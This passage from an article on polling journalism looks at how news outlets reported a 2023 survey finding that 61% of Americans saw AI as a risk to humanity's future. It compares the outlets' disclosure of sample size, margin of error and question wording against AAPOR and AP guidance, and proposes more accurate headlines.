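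People in the industry complained instead that AI's benefits were being overlooked. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist who founded Google X, told Reuters that the concerns were legitimate but that the discussion left out why people were building AI, which in his view was to improve people's lives. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said that uses such as drug discovery were less visible than ChatGPT. Both men had a stake in the industry's reputation, but their complaint also applies to the questionnaire. Three of its four statements described AI as harmful or uncontrollable and the fourth proposed a penalty, so people who were hopeful about AI could express that only by disagreeing.

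Reuters quoted a senator, an advocate and two technologists, but not a survey researcher, who might have explained what agreeing with such a statement means.

### What reporters should include

Pollsters and journalists have long had rules for reporting polls. AAPOR's code of ethics requires its members to disclose who sponsored and conducted a survey, the exact wording of the questions, whom they interviewed and how, and the dates and sample size. The AP Stylebook, the Associated Press manual that many American newsrooms follow, tells reporters to look for much the same facts and warns them not to exaggerate results.

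The topline that AP's polling partner, AP-NORC (2026), published for a May survey is an example of full disclosure. It begins with who conducted the survey, who paid for it, the dates and the number of interviews. It gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults and separate margins for Republicans, Democrats and independents, including 8.7 points for independents. A journalist reading it would know not to write a story about a 5-point change among independents.

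The news stories on AI and humanity followed some of the guidance.

| Story | Polling firm | Sample size | Dates | Margin of error or credibility interval | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Hill, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ars Technica, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechSpot, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
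| Business Insider, May 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lange and Alper, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the question on jobs |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some answer options |
| Landymore, September 2026 | Only the sponsor | "Over 2,000" | Month only | No | Some answer options |

Most of the stories reported a margin of error of around 2 points but left out the question wording, which could easily affect the result five times as much. Reporters probably do this because press releases end with the margin of error, while the wording is in a separate document that may not be available yet. Lange and Alper showed in 2025 that the question is easy to quote when they put its key words about job losses in their second paragraph.

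Length is no excuse in the 2023 case either. The whole statement is under 20 words long, while Reuters used about 30 to describe the sample, the dates and the credibility interval. Even the headline needed little more space. The original, leaving off the pollster's name, was 52 characters long:

*AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*

A version with the verb that Ipsos used, one of its hedges and an honest description of what respondents did would have been 55:

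*AI could risk humanity's future, 61% of Americans agree*

To match the question fully, the headline also needs the part about uncontrollable effects, which brings it to 80 characters:

*AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humanity's future, 61% of Americans agree*
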